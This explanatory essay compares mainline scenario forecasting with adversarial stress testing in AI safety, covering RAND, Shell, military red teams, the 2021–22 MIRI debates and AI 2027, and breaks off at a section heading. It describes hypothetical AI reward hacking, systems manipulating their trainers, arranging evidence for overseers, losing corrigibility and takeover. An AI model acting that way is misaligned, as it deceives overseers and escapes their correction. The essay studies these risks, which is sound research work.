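# Most-likely scenarios and adversarial stress tests as research methods in AI safety

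## What the two methods are and what each is meant to show

AI safety is the study of how to build, test and govern artificial intelligence systems without causing serious harm. Researchers want to know how to handle systems more capable than any they can examine today, so they have to reason about things they cannot yet observe. Two ways of doing this have become common. Some researchers describe how they think AI development will most likely go and work out what would help in that world. Others take a proposed safety method, meaning any way of training, testing or governing AI systems safely, and look for circumstances in which it fails.

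Suppose an AI company has to decide whether to rely on human ratings to train a powerful new system. People would compare or score the system's answers, and training would adjust the system to produce more of what they rate highly.

A forecaster would start by asking about the company and its surroundings, including how long the raters will be able to follow the system's work and what the staff will do when the first faults turn up. In her story, the raters might keep up for two years, then fall behind on long computer programs. The company might then bring in automated checkers that catch most of the faults, and tighten its procedures after one bad fault reaches customers. If she thinks this story is more likely than any other equally detailed one, it is her mainline scenario (a term AI safety researchers argued over in 2021–22). Instead of picking one story, she could work with a distribution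 over futures, which is a set of possible courses of events with a probability attached to each.

A stress-tester can ignore most of this and go straight to the rating procedure. If the rater cannot tell good work from work that merely looks good, training rewards both. Suppose the system writes a program too long for anyone to read, and the program passes the rater's few checks but fails at the actual job. The rater gives it a high mark, training reinforces this behaviour, and some months later the company gives the system work where a hidden fault does real damage. This is a failure story, a step-by-step account, consistent with what people know, of how a safety method could lead to a bad outcome. The system in this story is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment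 researcher, looks for a failure story for every proposal he considers. Adversarial stress test is the broader term for any deliberate search, on paper or by experiment, for conditions under which a safety method fails.

The forecaster and the stress-tester could agree on every fact, give the company different answers, and both be right. The forecaster might think the company will probably get by, while the stress-tester might think that ratings alone don't guarantee anything.

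### What would count against each

A forecaster claims that something will probably happen, and the outcome usually only partly shows whether the claim was right. Someone who gave rain a 70% chance may have had the probability exactly right even if the day was dry. Researchers can instead score many forecasts together. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the probability given to each event and its outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

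Forecasters' scores on AI questions have not been impressive. Convergence Analysis, a research group working on AI governance, cites a Brier score of 0.207 for predictions on yes-or-no AI questions at Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The group attributes this to forecasters' preference for starting with how often similar events have happened, since many questions about AI catastrophe have no similar events to count. It also points to a tournament in which subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records on earlier questions) debated the risk of extinction from AI for months and failed to converge. Forecasters in this area may also wait a long time to learn whether a prediction was right, and they will get few such results.

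A stress-tester doesn't need to estimate how likely a failure is if the claim being tested is general enough. If the company claims that training on human ratings always produces an honest system, one sound failure story refutes it, however odd the circumstances, just as one counterexample refutes a mathematical conjecture. But a story on paper can include a step that could not happen, and an experiment can produce a failure caused by the experimenters' own set-up, so either can be unsound.

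A failure story refutes only the claim it was tested against, and few companies would claim that ratings "always" work. If a company claims only that ratings work well enough alongside its other safeguards, the story identifies a problem those safeguards must handle, but someone still has to forecast how often the problem will occur and how bad it will be. An unsuccessful search also doesn't prove that no failure exists, since the next person to look may be better at finding one.

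### A story of ten steps

Long stories are less probable than they feel. Say the forecaster's story about ratings has ten steps, and she thinks each one 80% likely given the ones before. The probability of the whole story is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%.

She was confident at every step, and she should still accept odds of eight to one against the story as a whole.

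Her story may still be more likely than any other equally detailed story. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each step has two possible outcomes and that the one she chose has an 80% chance whatever happened earlier. There are then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, complete stories. The most likely alternatives differ from hers at a single step. Each has a probability of 0.8⁹ × 0.2, or about 2.7%, a quarter of hers, but there are ten of them, so together they come to about 27%. Stories that differ at exactly two steps add another 30%. So the forecaster should expect a future that resembles her story in most respects but differs from it somewhere.

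This also makes her forecast testable. By her own numbers, she should get about eight of the ten steps right, and the chance of getting four or fewer is below 1%. If she gets only four right, it would be reasonable to conclude that her numbers were wrong. If the story just fails to come true in full, she learns very little, because she gave that outcome a probability of 89%.

The arithmetic rests on what Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call the conjunction rule, which says that two things cannot be more likely to happen together than either is on its own. People's intuitions do not reliably follow this rule, because a combination of events can seem more typical than one of its parts. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on their experiments, applies the point to futurists, whose added details can make a prediction more plausible to the reader while making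 it less probable. Readers are therefore inclined to believe a vivid mainline scenario more than they should. The rule also makes it hard to compare forecasts that differ in detail. "The company will still be using human ratings in three years" is more probable than any ten-step story that includes it, simply because it claims less.

### Scenario writing at RAND and Shell

People were writing detailed accounts of possible futures long before AI safety became a field. Herman Kahn, a Cold War futurist at the RAND Corporation, is widely credited with originating the technique, according to *Scenario planning* by SRI, a research institute that helped formalize it. Kahn became known to the public through *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960. According to INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND*, he had left RAND to co-found the Hudson Institute by the time he published *Thinking About the Unthinkable* in 1962.

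RAND's analysts disagreed about how to study a kind of war that nobody had fought. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes two rival versions of a "Cold War Game" there in the mid-1950s. One group tried to quantify human behaviour for game-theory matrices but could not produce accurate numbers. In response, the social scientists built a political-military game, and universities and the State Department adopted their model.

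The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* defines a scenario as an attempt to describe, in some detail, a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation. It defends scenarios mostly as an aid to the analyst's own thinking. Writing out the sequence forces analysts to deal with details they could avoid in the abstract, and to consider political, military and psychological factors together. Invented cases can also partly make up for a shortage of real ones. The paper answers critics who find scenarios divorced from reality by saying that a scenario is not meant to predict, and that a bad one discredits itself rather than the method. It also warns against considering only the most probable situations, since history tends to produce sequences that most observers would have found implausible.

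That is a reasonable defence, but if the writer predicts nothing, no event can show that he was mistaken. Readers can then judge the scenario only by how plausible it seems, and the conjunction problem makes plausibility a poor guide.

*How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces the technique from American thermonuclear defense projects into corporate planning from the late 1960s onward. The best-known corporate user was the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Pierre Wack, an economist who ran its business environment planning from 1971 to 1981, had come across Kahn's approach while working for Shell in France. In *Scenarios* (1985), Wack argued that managers come to trust forecasts because they are often right, but that forecasts fail when the business environment shifts, which is when managers need them most. His alternative, scenario planning, was to write several contrasting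 futures and check how a strategy fares in each.

In September 1972 his team gave Shell's top managers two families of scenarios. In one, the oil supply was disrupted around 1975, when producing countries were due to renegotiate a price agreement. In the other, there was enough oil. The team did not believe the second family and wrote it to show managers how much they would have to believe to carry on as before. One of its scenarios, called "three-miracles", required three extremely unlikely things to happen at once. The first was that every oil province would yield the necessary reserves. Shell's exploration staff gave each province about a 30% chance of doing so, but only a very small chance that all of them would. (For just three independent provinces, the chance would be under 3%.) The second was that producing countries would willingly run down their reserves to suit their customers.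 The third was that no war, accident or unexpected peak in demand would ever make spare capacity necessary.

By 1973 the team had dropped the second family. Wack now considered the disruption "predetermined", just as heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges determines what will happen at Benares some days later. He made the disruption the central expectation and kept two "phantom" scenarios, in which it came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. Although Wack argued that no single right projection exists, he ended up with something close to a mainline scenario on the one point he considered settled.

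The oil embargo came in the autumn of 1973. Wack had predicted the disruption correctly, but was off by about two years on the date. He reports that in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on the scenarios. He was describing his own department's success after the event, and his account gives no way to compare Shell with companies that wrote equally careful scenarios and prepared for something that never came.

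### Red teams

Stress testing grew out of military practice. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a study for the US Secretary of Defense, uses "red team" for a group that an organization sets up to challenge its own plans, programs and assumptions. Some red teams play the enemy, while others act as devil's advocates or offer independent judgment. WTOP's *Red teaming, the Cold War-era tactic now used to test cybersecurity defenses* (2026) repeats the usual account that the US military popularized the idea during the Cold War. The board finds earlier examples under other names, including war games at the US Naval War College between 1923 and 1935, which showed that aircraft carriers could operate independently of battleships.

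The board's contrast between what an adversary is likely to do and what an adversary could do matters most for AI safety. Intelligence officers estimate what is likely from evidence about the adversary, while a red team can use physics and engineering to explore what is possible. The US Navy's program for protecting its missile submarines, which began in the early 1970s, took the red team's approach. It assessed threats by technical feasibility and operational realities and left culture and geopolitics aside.

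For each mission, a program at Kirtland Air Force Base gathered about half a dozen young officers and civilians with recent engineering degrees, gave them no classified information, and asked them to devise ways of defeating American missile defenses. They often built the devices as well, using standard machine tools and commercial electronics, and several flew in tests. A working device shows that relatively unsophisticated people can make one, but not whether any hostile state would try to. The Defense Science Board could not tell whether the program had much effect on missile defense. It found more generally that threats devised by red teams influenced missile defense less than threats drawn from intelligence.

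Organizations can also spoil a stress test by ignoring what it reveals. In May 1942 the Japanese navy spent four days gaming its planned attack on Midway. Rear Admiral Ugaki, who was presiding, set aside the umpires' rulings when they went against the Japanese side. When somebody asked how the carrier force would respond if enemy carriers appeared on its flank, the vague answer suggested that no plan existed, and nobody went on to make one. In the battle a month later, enemy carriers did appear on its flank.

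Computer security adopted the adversarial approach early. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted a version of Multics, a multi-user computer system, that people with different security clearances could use without reaching data they were not cleared to see. According to Multicians, a site on the system's history, a "tiger team" from the Air Force and the research organization MITRE searched the existing system for security problems. Karger and Schell (1974), in *Multics Security Evaluation*, reported on work done between March 1972 and June 1973. The Air Force's requirement allowed no exceptions, so one user reading one forbidden file would have violated it, and nobody had to estimate how often users would try. Red teaming is now standard in cybersecurity and, according to WTOP, is increasingly used in AI safety.

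### Three questions to ask of each case

Three questions seem to provide a common basis for comparing such varied research: what did the researchers examine, what could prove them wrong, and what could other people learn from the result?

Wack examined an oil market, and the Navy's analysts examined a submarine force. Keeping track of what each study examined prevents a common misreading, in which someone dismisses a failure story as improbable although its writer never claimed it was probable. The distinction also suggests how each kind of work could be proved wrong. A forecaster is discredited when enough of the dated steps they predicted fail to happen. To refute a failure story, a critic has to find a step that could not occur, or repeat the experiment and see the failure disappear.

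It is hard to know in advance how much others will learn from either method, because that depends on what they get to see. If a forecaster has written down the steps in her scenario, a reader who disagrees with her probabilities can still find the step where they disagree. A counterexample could help everyone who relies on the same safety method, but only if they see it, and military experience suggests they may not. The Defense Science Board lists leaks to outsiders among the typical causes of red team failure, because decision makers lose confidence in a team that leaks. Confidentiality helps a red team keep that confidence, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the team's work.

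## The 2021–22 dispute over whether to have a mainline

In late 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small group that studies the long-term dangers of AI, began publishing a series of online conversations about how hard it will be to make very capable systems safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder and by far the most pessimistic participant, argued with Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Richard Ngo and others, who take the danger seriously but think humanity's chances are better. The transcripts run to almost 200,000 words. MIRI dates the last conversation, between Shah and Yudkowsky, to 6–14 November 2021. It was published at the end of February 2022, and a thread called *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* then opened on the forum LessWrong, where readers could question the participants. Much of the early discussion there was about method, especially whether people who argue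 about the future of AI should have one particular future in mind.

### "Not absurd"

Matthew Gray, who posts as Vaniver, started the dispute. To him, Yudkowsky seemed to speak from a single coherent picture of the world, while other researchers often seemed to say things that were merely "not absurd". He thought their claims passed a shallow check for plausibility but did not describe what they expected to happen, or as he put it, were not on their mainline.

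Suppose a company trains its AI system on human ratings. Someone objects that the raters will soon be unable to follow the system's work, and a researcher replies that automated checkers might help. She may be right, but it is unclear from her reply whether she expects the company to build such checkers, expects them to work, or has just noticed that nothing rules them out. Vaniver thought Ngo had done something similar in the conversations, balancing Yudkowsky's pessimism with optimism that did not match what Ngo himself expected.

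Vaniver was unsure what caused the difference and offered three explanations. Yudkowsky might be better at putting his picture into words, or he might think differently. Or the coherence might be an illusion, with Yudkowsky using narrow models like everyone else but feeling more confident that they apply broadly.

Ngo pressed the last possibility, pointing out that other people seem to lack a full picture both when they know less than you do and when you are overconfident, so you can't tell from the impression which is the case. He added that the roles seemed to reverse when Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to forecast the next decade of machine learning. Vaniver partly agreed, saying that Christiano was willing to be specific on that subject and Yudkowsky was not, but thought that Yudkowsky was only admitting he had no special knowledge.

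### Keeping many futures in mind

Christiano did not think the complaint described him. He said he had a broad distribution over possible worlds, which let him give probabilities for far more questions than Yudkowsky was willing to answer. He doubted that "mainline" was a good way to describe such a distribution except in unusual cases. He also distrusted neat stories that fit everything, because in his experience they seldom work unless written in hindsight.

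He described his own thinking as something like drawing random samples. He imagines a number of possible futures, and if he notices that one contradicts itself, he draws a new set. Nobody can imagine a future in full, so he relies on intuitions about which features go together and only occasionally fleshes out an example to test them. Vaniver sometimes instead keeps two to five fairly complete hypotheses and adjusts the weight he gives each as evidence comes in. He compared this to particle filtering, a statistical technique that tracks something by reweighting a set of guesses about it.

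Christiano also explained why asking people for their mainlines might not settle much. Yudkowsky believes in strong regularities that should hold in every plausible future. When somebody describes a hopeful world, he looks for where it breaks one of them and calls that feature improbable. The other person thinks the story is improbable only in the way every detailed story is. Both agree that any particular world is unlikely, so the exchange goes nowhere. This seems right, and it suggests that a critic should state the regularity and the reason for believing it. For example, somebody could test the claim that automated checkers built from the same kind of system will miss the same faults, whereas a critic who only calls the checkers implausible gives the researcher nothing to answer.

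Shah's objection was more fundamental. On the usual Bayesian account, an ideal reasoner keeps a list of hypotheses and adjusts the probability of each as evidence arrives. Talking only about the mainline sounded to him like keeping one hypothesis and dropping the rest. When he says that something may happen, he means that he assigns meaningful probability to futures in which it does, and he saw no reason to push a 5% chance down to zero to simplify the picture. He has a mainline about whether the pavement will be wet if it rains, but he could not see why he should have one about something as complicated as the future of AI.

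He expected the objection that no human brain can add up probabilities across thousands of complete worlds, so he must really be guessing 30% from some surface feature. He agreed that he only approximates the ideal. But he tries to tie his probabilities to specific worlds he finds plausible, works some of them out in more detail to see which features go together, and checks his numbers against each other. He thought this was a better response to limited brainpower than retreating to a single world.

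The dispute arose partly because people meant different things by "mainline". Shah took it to mean a confident view in which the answers to many separate questions each have a probability above 50%. Vaniver meant the most probable hypothesis, even if its probability was well below 50%. The forecaster's ten-step story about ratings could count as a mainline under either definition, despite its overall probability of 11%. After Vaniver gave his definition, Shah said that he had spoken from his mainline at some points in the conversations, and that the worlds he described at other points were among his ten most likely.

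Vaniver also suspected that a mainline might cover only some of the facts. It is easy to predict that the number of apples sold will equal the number bought, but much harder to predict their price. Someone who considers only the predictable quantities could have a firm mainline about them and still say, when asked about the others, that the future is hard to predict. This would explain how Yudkowsky could sound so sure about the outcome yet so reluctant to forecast the next few years.

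### A claim that nobody meant as a forecast

Some remarks support an argument without describing anyone's mainline. Shah gave one of his own as an example. He had said that with unlimited capacity for oversight, people could understand everything about an AI system and re-engineer it to be safe. He did not expect anyone to have unlimited oversight. He had tried to think of a scenario in which such oversight exists and things still go badly, found that he couldn't, and concluded that strong enough oversight would solve the problem.

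Shah had, in effect, run a small adversarial stress test on paper and found no failures. Vaniver repeated it and found several. The overseers might first check the features they want, such as whether the AI will cure cancer, like what they find, and press the button before discovering what else the plan involves. Or they might discover the flaw, but someone might steal the code and run it anyway because the plan is good enough for the thieves. Re-engineering the system might also take so long that a less careful competitor finishes first.

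Shah set aside theft and competition because his claim was about the technical problem of getting a system to have the aims its developers intend. He found the story about the overseers implausible, since people could check more carefully and would notice if the AI had arranged the evidence to please them. Vaniver answered that the AI need not arrange anything, since programmers already find the bugs that stop a program from working and miss the ones that nobody wrote a test for. Much of the disagreement was about which claim they were testing, and they reached that question only after several rounds of counterexamples. Still, it took a second person to think of a failure story that fell at least partly within Shah's claim.

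### Checking that the parts fit together

Nate Soares, who also worked at MIRI, and John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gave the best defence of concrete stories, though neither claimed that a story has to be likely.

Soares accepted that people can reason about many scenarios at once. They commonly do so, he wrote, by thinking about the scenarios' properties, much as one might think about evenness and oddness instead of imagining every number. The danger is losing track of which properties exclude each other. Someone who claims to be imagining a number that is both even and odd can't defend the claim by pointing out that 14 is even and 7 is odd. They have to produce one number that is both. Soares thought almost nobody visibly tried to do the equivalent for hopeful futures with artificial general intelligence (AGI). He asked Shah to describe one such world to Yudkowsky in full, if Shah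 had worked out even one in detail.

Wentworth described the same check as a habit from mathematical modelling. A modeller writes down conditions that a system should satisfy, such as conservation of energy, and hopes to derive predictions from them. Before spending weeks on proofs, she looks for one example that satisfies every condition. Finding one shows that the conditions don't contradict each other. It also shows which features the conditions fix and which they leave free, and she may notice that a fixed feature looks unrealistic. Wentworth expected modellers to find most problems by noticing such features. Another participant, habryka, quoted the physicist Richard Feynman, who used to follow mathematicians by picturing an object and altering it as they added conditions, until they stated a theorem that was false of his object.

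In forecasting, the conditions are things that tend to happen, and the modeller looks for a future that broadly matches them. A mainline can serve as an example of such a future. Wentworth said explicitly that the mainline as a whole need not be probable.

To see what the check can catch, suppose the company wants three things to be true of its rating scheme: the raters can follow the system's work (A), the system does very hard work (B), and checking takes few resources (C). Suppose also that only three worlds are possible, all equally likely.

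| World | A: raters can follow the work | B: the system does very hard work | C: checking is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | yes | yes | no |
| BC | no | yes | yes |
| AC | yes | no | yes |

Each property holds in two worlds out of three, so each has a probability of 2/3. All three never hold together, so the probability of the outcome the company is hoping for is 0. A researcher who looks at the properties separately and treats them as independent will multiply:

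2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/27, or about 30%.

Checking the properties two at a time won't reveal the mistake, because every pair occurs together in one of the worlds. She has to try to describe a world with all three. She will then have to explain how raters follow very hard work without spending much time on it, and may see that she can't.

The same three worlds show the danger of building a mainline one question at a time. The researcher would rightly answer yes with 67% confidence if asked about each property separately. But combining her three best answers gives ABC, the one combination that cannot happen. Shah was therefore right to worry about this way of reasoning, and the remedy was the one Soares recommended.

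She does not need a mainline to notice this mistake. If she drew complete worlds at random, as Christiano says he does, she would get AB, BC and AC over and over and never ABC. If the true probability of ABC were 30%, ten draws in a row would all miss it only about 3% of the time, so she would soon suspect her estimate. The mistake comes from never filling in the details of any world, however many she has in mind.

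The check is also limited because finding an example shows only that the properties can hold together, not how often they do. If the table had a fourth world in which all three hold, with a probability of one in a thousand, the researcher could produce her example, but 30% would still be far too high. Wentworth suggested that a good example would show that a high probability for some of the conditions does not imply a low probability for others. That seems too strong unless the example is also fairly typical.

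### How much Shah conceded

Vaniver argued that it was worth having a mainline on this subject, though not that people should always have one. He compared it to a startup's plan. A founder benefits from having a plan in which the whole business works, even if she thinks events will almost certainly not follow it exactly, because writing it makes her find out whether customers would pay for the product she can afford to build.

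Shah agreed that Wentworth's technique was very useful, and that anyone whose distribution happens to contain a mainline gets similar benefits from it. He objected to the name because Vaniver seemed to think that a person has one mainline at a time, while the technique works with any number of examples. Wentworth replied that he had never meant the name to cover the whole technique. He said that keeping track of a mainline was one way of applying the technique, and that the technique's value was the main reason to keep track of one.

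By this stage they agreed on most of what a researcher should do, but still disagreed about whether one story deserves special treatment. The consistency check doesn't justify special treatment, because it works with any complete example. The startup comparison offers a better reason. A founder can run only one business, and a company deciding what to do about its raters has to choose one course of action, which is easier to plan with a particular future in mind. But the company might then pick the future in which its choice matters most, which may not be the most likely one.

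Another participant in the thread suggested keeping two mainlines when the evidence is evenly split, and warned against rushing to adopt any mainline in some situations. One is when a person is learning so fast that their beliefs change from day to day. Another is when they see ten quite different outcomes at about 10% each, because the choice of mainline then depends on arbitrary decisions about how to group the outcomes.

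### Yudkowsky's argument about vagueness

Yudkowsky had also made a more contentious claim, which went beyond the question of how to reason well. In the last conversation, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, he argued that vagueness makes other people hopeful. He said they describe AI systems so abstractly that the systems' properties can change to suit the argument.

Yudkowsky's example was an AGI that "just helps humans". Its defender can call it powerful enough to change the world by briefly imagining it handing over complete instructions for building molecular machinery, then call it perfectly safe by imagining it giving a mathematician a hint about a proof. Each claim is true of some system, but Yudkowsky doubted that both are true of any one system. He argued that anyone who specifies the system fully will see that whatever gives it a good property in one place gives it a bad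 one somewhere else.

Shah said that this did not describe him, though he admitted that he usually speaks abstractly. Stories of catastrophe seemed just as vague to him, especially about how people would build the superintelligence and why it would end up with aims bad enough to kill everyone. He thought that simple concrete stories about the future are wrong and complicated ones don't sound plausible, whether they end well or badly.

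He then offered some anyway. An AI assistant could inspect another system's neural network, run experiments on it, and give its parts names that people understand. It could even rewrite the network as readable code. Or it could search for inputs that make the other system behave badly, which the developers could use for training or testing.

Yudkowsky thought these examples proved his point. People who talk about "AI helping with alignment", he said, might mean a brilliant system that supplies a new way of building AI, which would be powerful but deadly, or just help with literature reviews, which would be safe but useless. Shah turned out to mean new techniques for reading neural networks, which Yudkowsky had always expected people to try but had never expected to be enough. Yudkowsky said better tools of this kind would give stronger evidence that a system was planning to kill its makers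 but would not help them stop it. Shah replied that training on the bad inputs would change the system as well as reveal its faults. He agreed that separating the three meanings was useful but said this had not uncovered their real disagreement.

Shah then asked for a concrete story of disaster, and kept asking for detail about its early steps. Yudkowsky imagined a scaled-up version of something like MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play games without being given the rules. In his story, developers train the system on video games, text, images, puzzles and robotics tasks. It becomes good at planning and learns a good deal about people from reading a vast amount of their writing. It notices that people affect how well it does on its tasks and begins to manipulate them. The company recognizes the warning sign but can't fix the cause, and meanwhile it gets easier for others to build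 the same thing.

Shah accepted that most of this would happen eventually, though perhaps not so quickly. The two then narrowed their dispute to a system trained only on tasks where it is too weak to do harm and people can judge its answers. Would what it learned still hold on tasks powerful enough to be dangerous? Yudkowsky strongly expected that the system's ability would carry over but its willingness to accept correction would not. Shah thought one could not be confident either way about whether such a system was safe. The two men's stories provided no evidence on this question, but they made clear that evidence on it was needed.

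### Free parameters and optimism

Later in the same conversation, Yudkowsky generalized his claim, saying that any consistent and reasonable story about underlying mechanisms will give a less hopeful forecast than "freely combining surface desiderata", meaning listing the features one would like and assuming they can go together. Shah said he didn't understand why that should be true of every such story. Vaniver took the exchange to *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* because he thought that either the principle was right and the whole field should adopt it, or he was badly confused.

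Vaniver put this in terms of free parameters, meaning details that a person has not pinned down and can adjust as the argument requires. He argued that even one too many could let somebody believe in a 5% chance of doom when the true figure was 100%. He had made the same kind of mistake with Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of combining voters' rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. He didn't believe the theorem until he had to write out an entire voting rule that met them and found that he couldn't.

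Shah accepted the principle in the abstract but thought it showed little about his own estimate. Someone who combined the most hopeful features would arrive at a chance of doom close to zero. Shah's estimate was far above that, so the principle could be true without showing that his number was too low, let alone that doom was nearly certain. He was trying to predict what AI systems will be like from what their developers select for in training, rather than combining the features he hoped for. He agreed that fewer free parameters are better, other things being equal, but argued that extra parameters only make a person's errors larger. A critic who predicts that those errors will be optimistic must first assume that the person is biased towards optimism, and Shah did not think he was.

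Vaniver replied that the lean was mathematical. Removing constraints from a problem can't shrink the set of apparent solutions, so it can only make you more inclined to think that a solution exists.

Shah then worked out that they had different models in mind. In Vaniver's model, a person searches through possible designs, describes them by a few features, treats the features as independent, and looks for a combination that would solve the problem. Shah agreed that this procedure finds solutions where none exist and never misses one that does exist. In his own model, the features describe the world rather than the design. He takes one proposal, asks what would have to be true of the world for it to work, estimates the probability of each condition, and multiplies the probabilities. He claimed that this method has no built-in bias towards optimism.

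Vaniver tested the claim on whole numbers. Half are even and half are odd, so multiplying gives a 25% chance that a number is both, but the right answer is zero. Shah replied with an example of the opposite error. Half of all whole numbers are even and a quarter are divisible by 4, so multiplying gives a 12.5% chance that a number is both, but the right answer is 25% because every number divisible by 4 is even. Multiplying overestimates the probability when the features tend to exclude each other and underestimates it when they tend to occur together.

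Now suppose that all three of the company's properties hold in two of the three worlds and none holds in the third. Each property still has a probability of 2/3, and multiplying still gives about 30%, but the true probability that all three hold is 67%. If the researcher knows only that each property has a probability of 2/3, the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 67%, so her estimate could be too high or too low.

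They also gave examples from engineering. Vaniver cited an analysis of plans for cultured meat, in which a larger bioreactor does better on some criteria and a smaller one on others. As he read it, the projections assumed progress on all the criteria at once, which would need a reactor both much bigger and much smaller than existing ones. Shah cited OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the team video game Dota 2 at a high level. People had listed the abilities it would need, including long-range planning, teamwork, and working out what the opposing team was doing out of sight, and thought it very unlikely that one algorithm would show them all. As Shah understood it, a standard learning method with a few adjustments was enough to produce them all.

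Shah's reply holds for a single proposal assessed on its own, but he acknowledged that searching through many proposals is different. Suppose a researcher thinks of ten safety methods that all depend on the same fact about the world, and gives that fact a 10% chance of being true. If she treats the methods as ten independent chances, she will put the probability that at least one works at 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The true probability is at most 10%, because all ten fail if the fact is false. Shah said that he did not reason in this way, and nothing he wrote in the thread suggests otherwise. But researchers do tend to look through many ideas and pursue the ones that look best, which will include many that were overrated. This selection is enough to make researchers lean somewhat towards hope, even if none of them is hopeful by temperament.

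The same reasoning applies to people who search for failures, because a failure story with enough loose details can also combine features that exclude each other. For example, the story might need a system to be naive enough to show its bad aims in one step and cunning enough to hide them in the next. People who search vaguely tend to find whatever they are looking for, so the free-parameters argument supports demanding detail from both optimists and pessimists. Neither toy model can show whether safety and great capability exclude each other in AI, as Yudkowsky believes they do.

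A participant called Ray cautioned against relying on introspection to rule out bias. Someone used to tell him that his arguments came from a particular bias, and he would introspect, find good reasons for them, and reject the charge. He later decided that both of them had been right, because his thinking had been perhaps 65% good argument and 15% that bias. He did not claim to know whether the same was true of Shah.

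### Preparing for an unknown miracle

Yudkowsky also had a practical reason for focusing on the mainline. In a discussion published in November 2021, he said that he saw no plan with a reasonable chance of success. He could only hope for a miracle, meaning a helpful event that his understanding of the world did not allow for. Nobody can say in advance what that event will be, so he thought the best preparation was probably to do as well as possible on the mainline, even while expecting to lose there. He described this as dying "with more dignity", and argued that people who were doing well on the mainline would be better placed to use a miracle if one came.

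The advice guards against the temptation to plan around convenient assumptions. A researcher who finds the likely future hopeless can assume, for example, that governments will cooperate, and work on what would help in that case. If she hits another obstacle, she can assume that away too. Three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, leave her working on a future with a probability of 0.8%. By contrast, skilled staff, careful habits and good tools for examining AI systems would be useful in many futures, including ones she has not thought of.

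Yudkowsky's advice is less persuasive for someone who can name the alternatives. A researcher might be able to raise the chance of success by one percentage point in a future she considers 60% likely, or by ten points in a future she considers 20% likely. The first choice adds 0.6 points to the overall chance of success and the second adds 2. Someone who, like Shah, assigns substantial probability to several futures will often face such choices. The advice makes most sense to people who share Yudkowsky's belief that each particular way to avoid catastrophe is extremely improbable.

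It is also hard to tell whether anybody is following the advice well. In the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* thread, someone asked Yudkowsky what evidence would make him think people were well prepared for a miracle. The questioner suggested signs such as a secret advance as impressive as the language model GPT-3 at an organization that cared about alignment, or a covid vaccine made by members of the forum's own community. These would show general competence, but not that it was the kind a miracle would require.

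### Karnofsky's hopeful story

Soares had asked for one hopeful world in detail, and another reader of the thread similarly asked Christiano, Ngo or Shah for a story full of "implausibly concrete details" in which things go well. Shah pointed to a document he had written a couple of years earlier, which was mostly about what organizations do before anyone has a system that could kill everyone. A reader objected that if the tools for inspecting AI systems worked, they would reveal that the AI was planning to kill people but would not give anyone a way to fix it, so the story seemed to rely on a miracle at the crucial moment. Shah agreed that the document did not address that argument.

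Holden Karnofsky made a fuller attempt in *Success without dignity*, published in March 2023. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and chose the title as a reply to Yudkowsky's phrase. He used a method he calls nearcasting, in which he asks how events would go if people developed transformative AI soon, in a world otherwise much like today's. He did not claim that this was the most likely timing. The assumption is useful because the writer can take today's companies and training methods as given and can't rely on inventions that nobody has made yet.

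In earlier nearcasts, Karnofsky had told success stories in which a leading AI company and an organization that sets and monitors safety standards both make a long series of good decisions. *Success without dignity* assumes most of that help is missing, and that the research communities concerned with misaligned AI hardly grow in size or influence and produce no very surprising insights. Karnofsky argued that humanity would still have a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover. Systems of roughly human ability might not have dangerous aims if their developers take fairly basic precautions. The developers could then use large numbers of these systems to work on safety and security before much more capable ones arrive, and that might be enough to deal with less careful developers as well. He thought the outcome could go many ways, and that this made further effort more valuable.

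This partly does what Soares wanted. Karnofsky combines the technical problem and the behaviour of companies in one scenario with stated conditions, so a reader can check whether the parts fit together. The scenario also doesn't depend on unusually wise decisions, so critics can't dismiss it for assuming them.

Karnofsky's account is vaguest on the point Yudkowsky would check first, which is how an AI system comes to have acceptable aims. Karnofsky says that basic precautions might be enough, but he does not describe a particular system, what its developers trained it on, or why its aims turned out acceptable. He leaves several possibilities open and relies on one of them happening by luck. That is reasonable in an argument that the chance of success is not negligible, since many unlikely routes can add up to such a chance. But Soares had asked for a single world in which every property holds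 together, and Karnofsky assumes the property in dispute. Yudkowsky and Shah had got stuck on the same issue in November 2021, when they disagreed about whether good behaviour learned in safe conditions will last in dangerous ones. More detail about companies and governments would not have helped with that, though AI 2027, a forecast written as one dated story, provided a great deal of it two years after Karnofsky's account.

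## AI 2027, a forecast written as one dated story

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a new nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a story about the next few years of AI development, told month by month once it reaches 2027. It follows OpenBrain, an invented American company, as it automates its programming and then its research, races a Chinese rival, and finds signs that its best system is working against it. The nonprofit called the story its best guess and said its goal was predictive accuracy. The story's many dates and numbers make it much easier to check against events than Karnofsky's account of how things might go well.

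Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content of *AI 2027*, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. Kokotajlo had worked on governance at OpenAI, where he wrote detailed internal reports on how the race for AGI might unfold, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He left in 2024 over concerns that the company was acting recklessly. Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting program.

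### An earlier story about 2026

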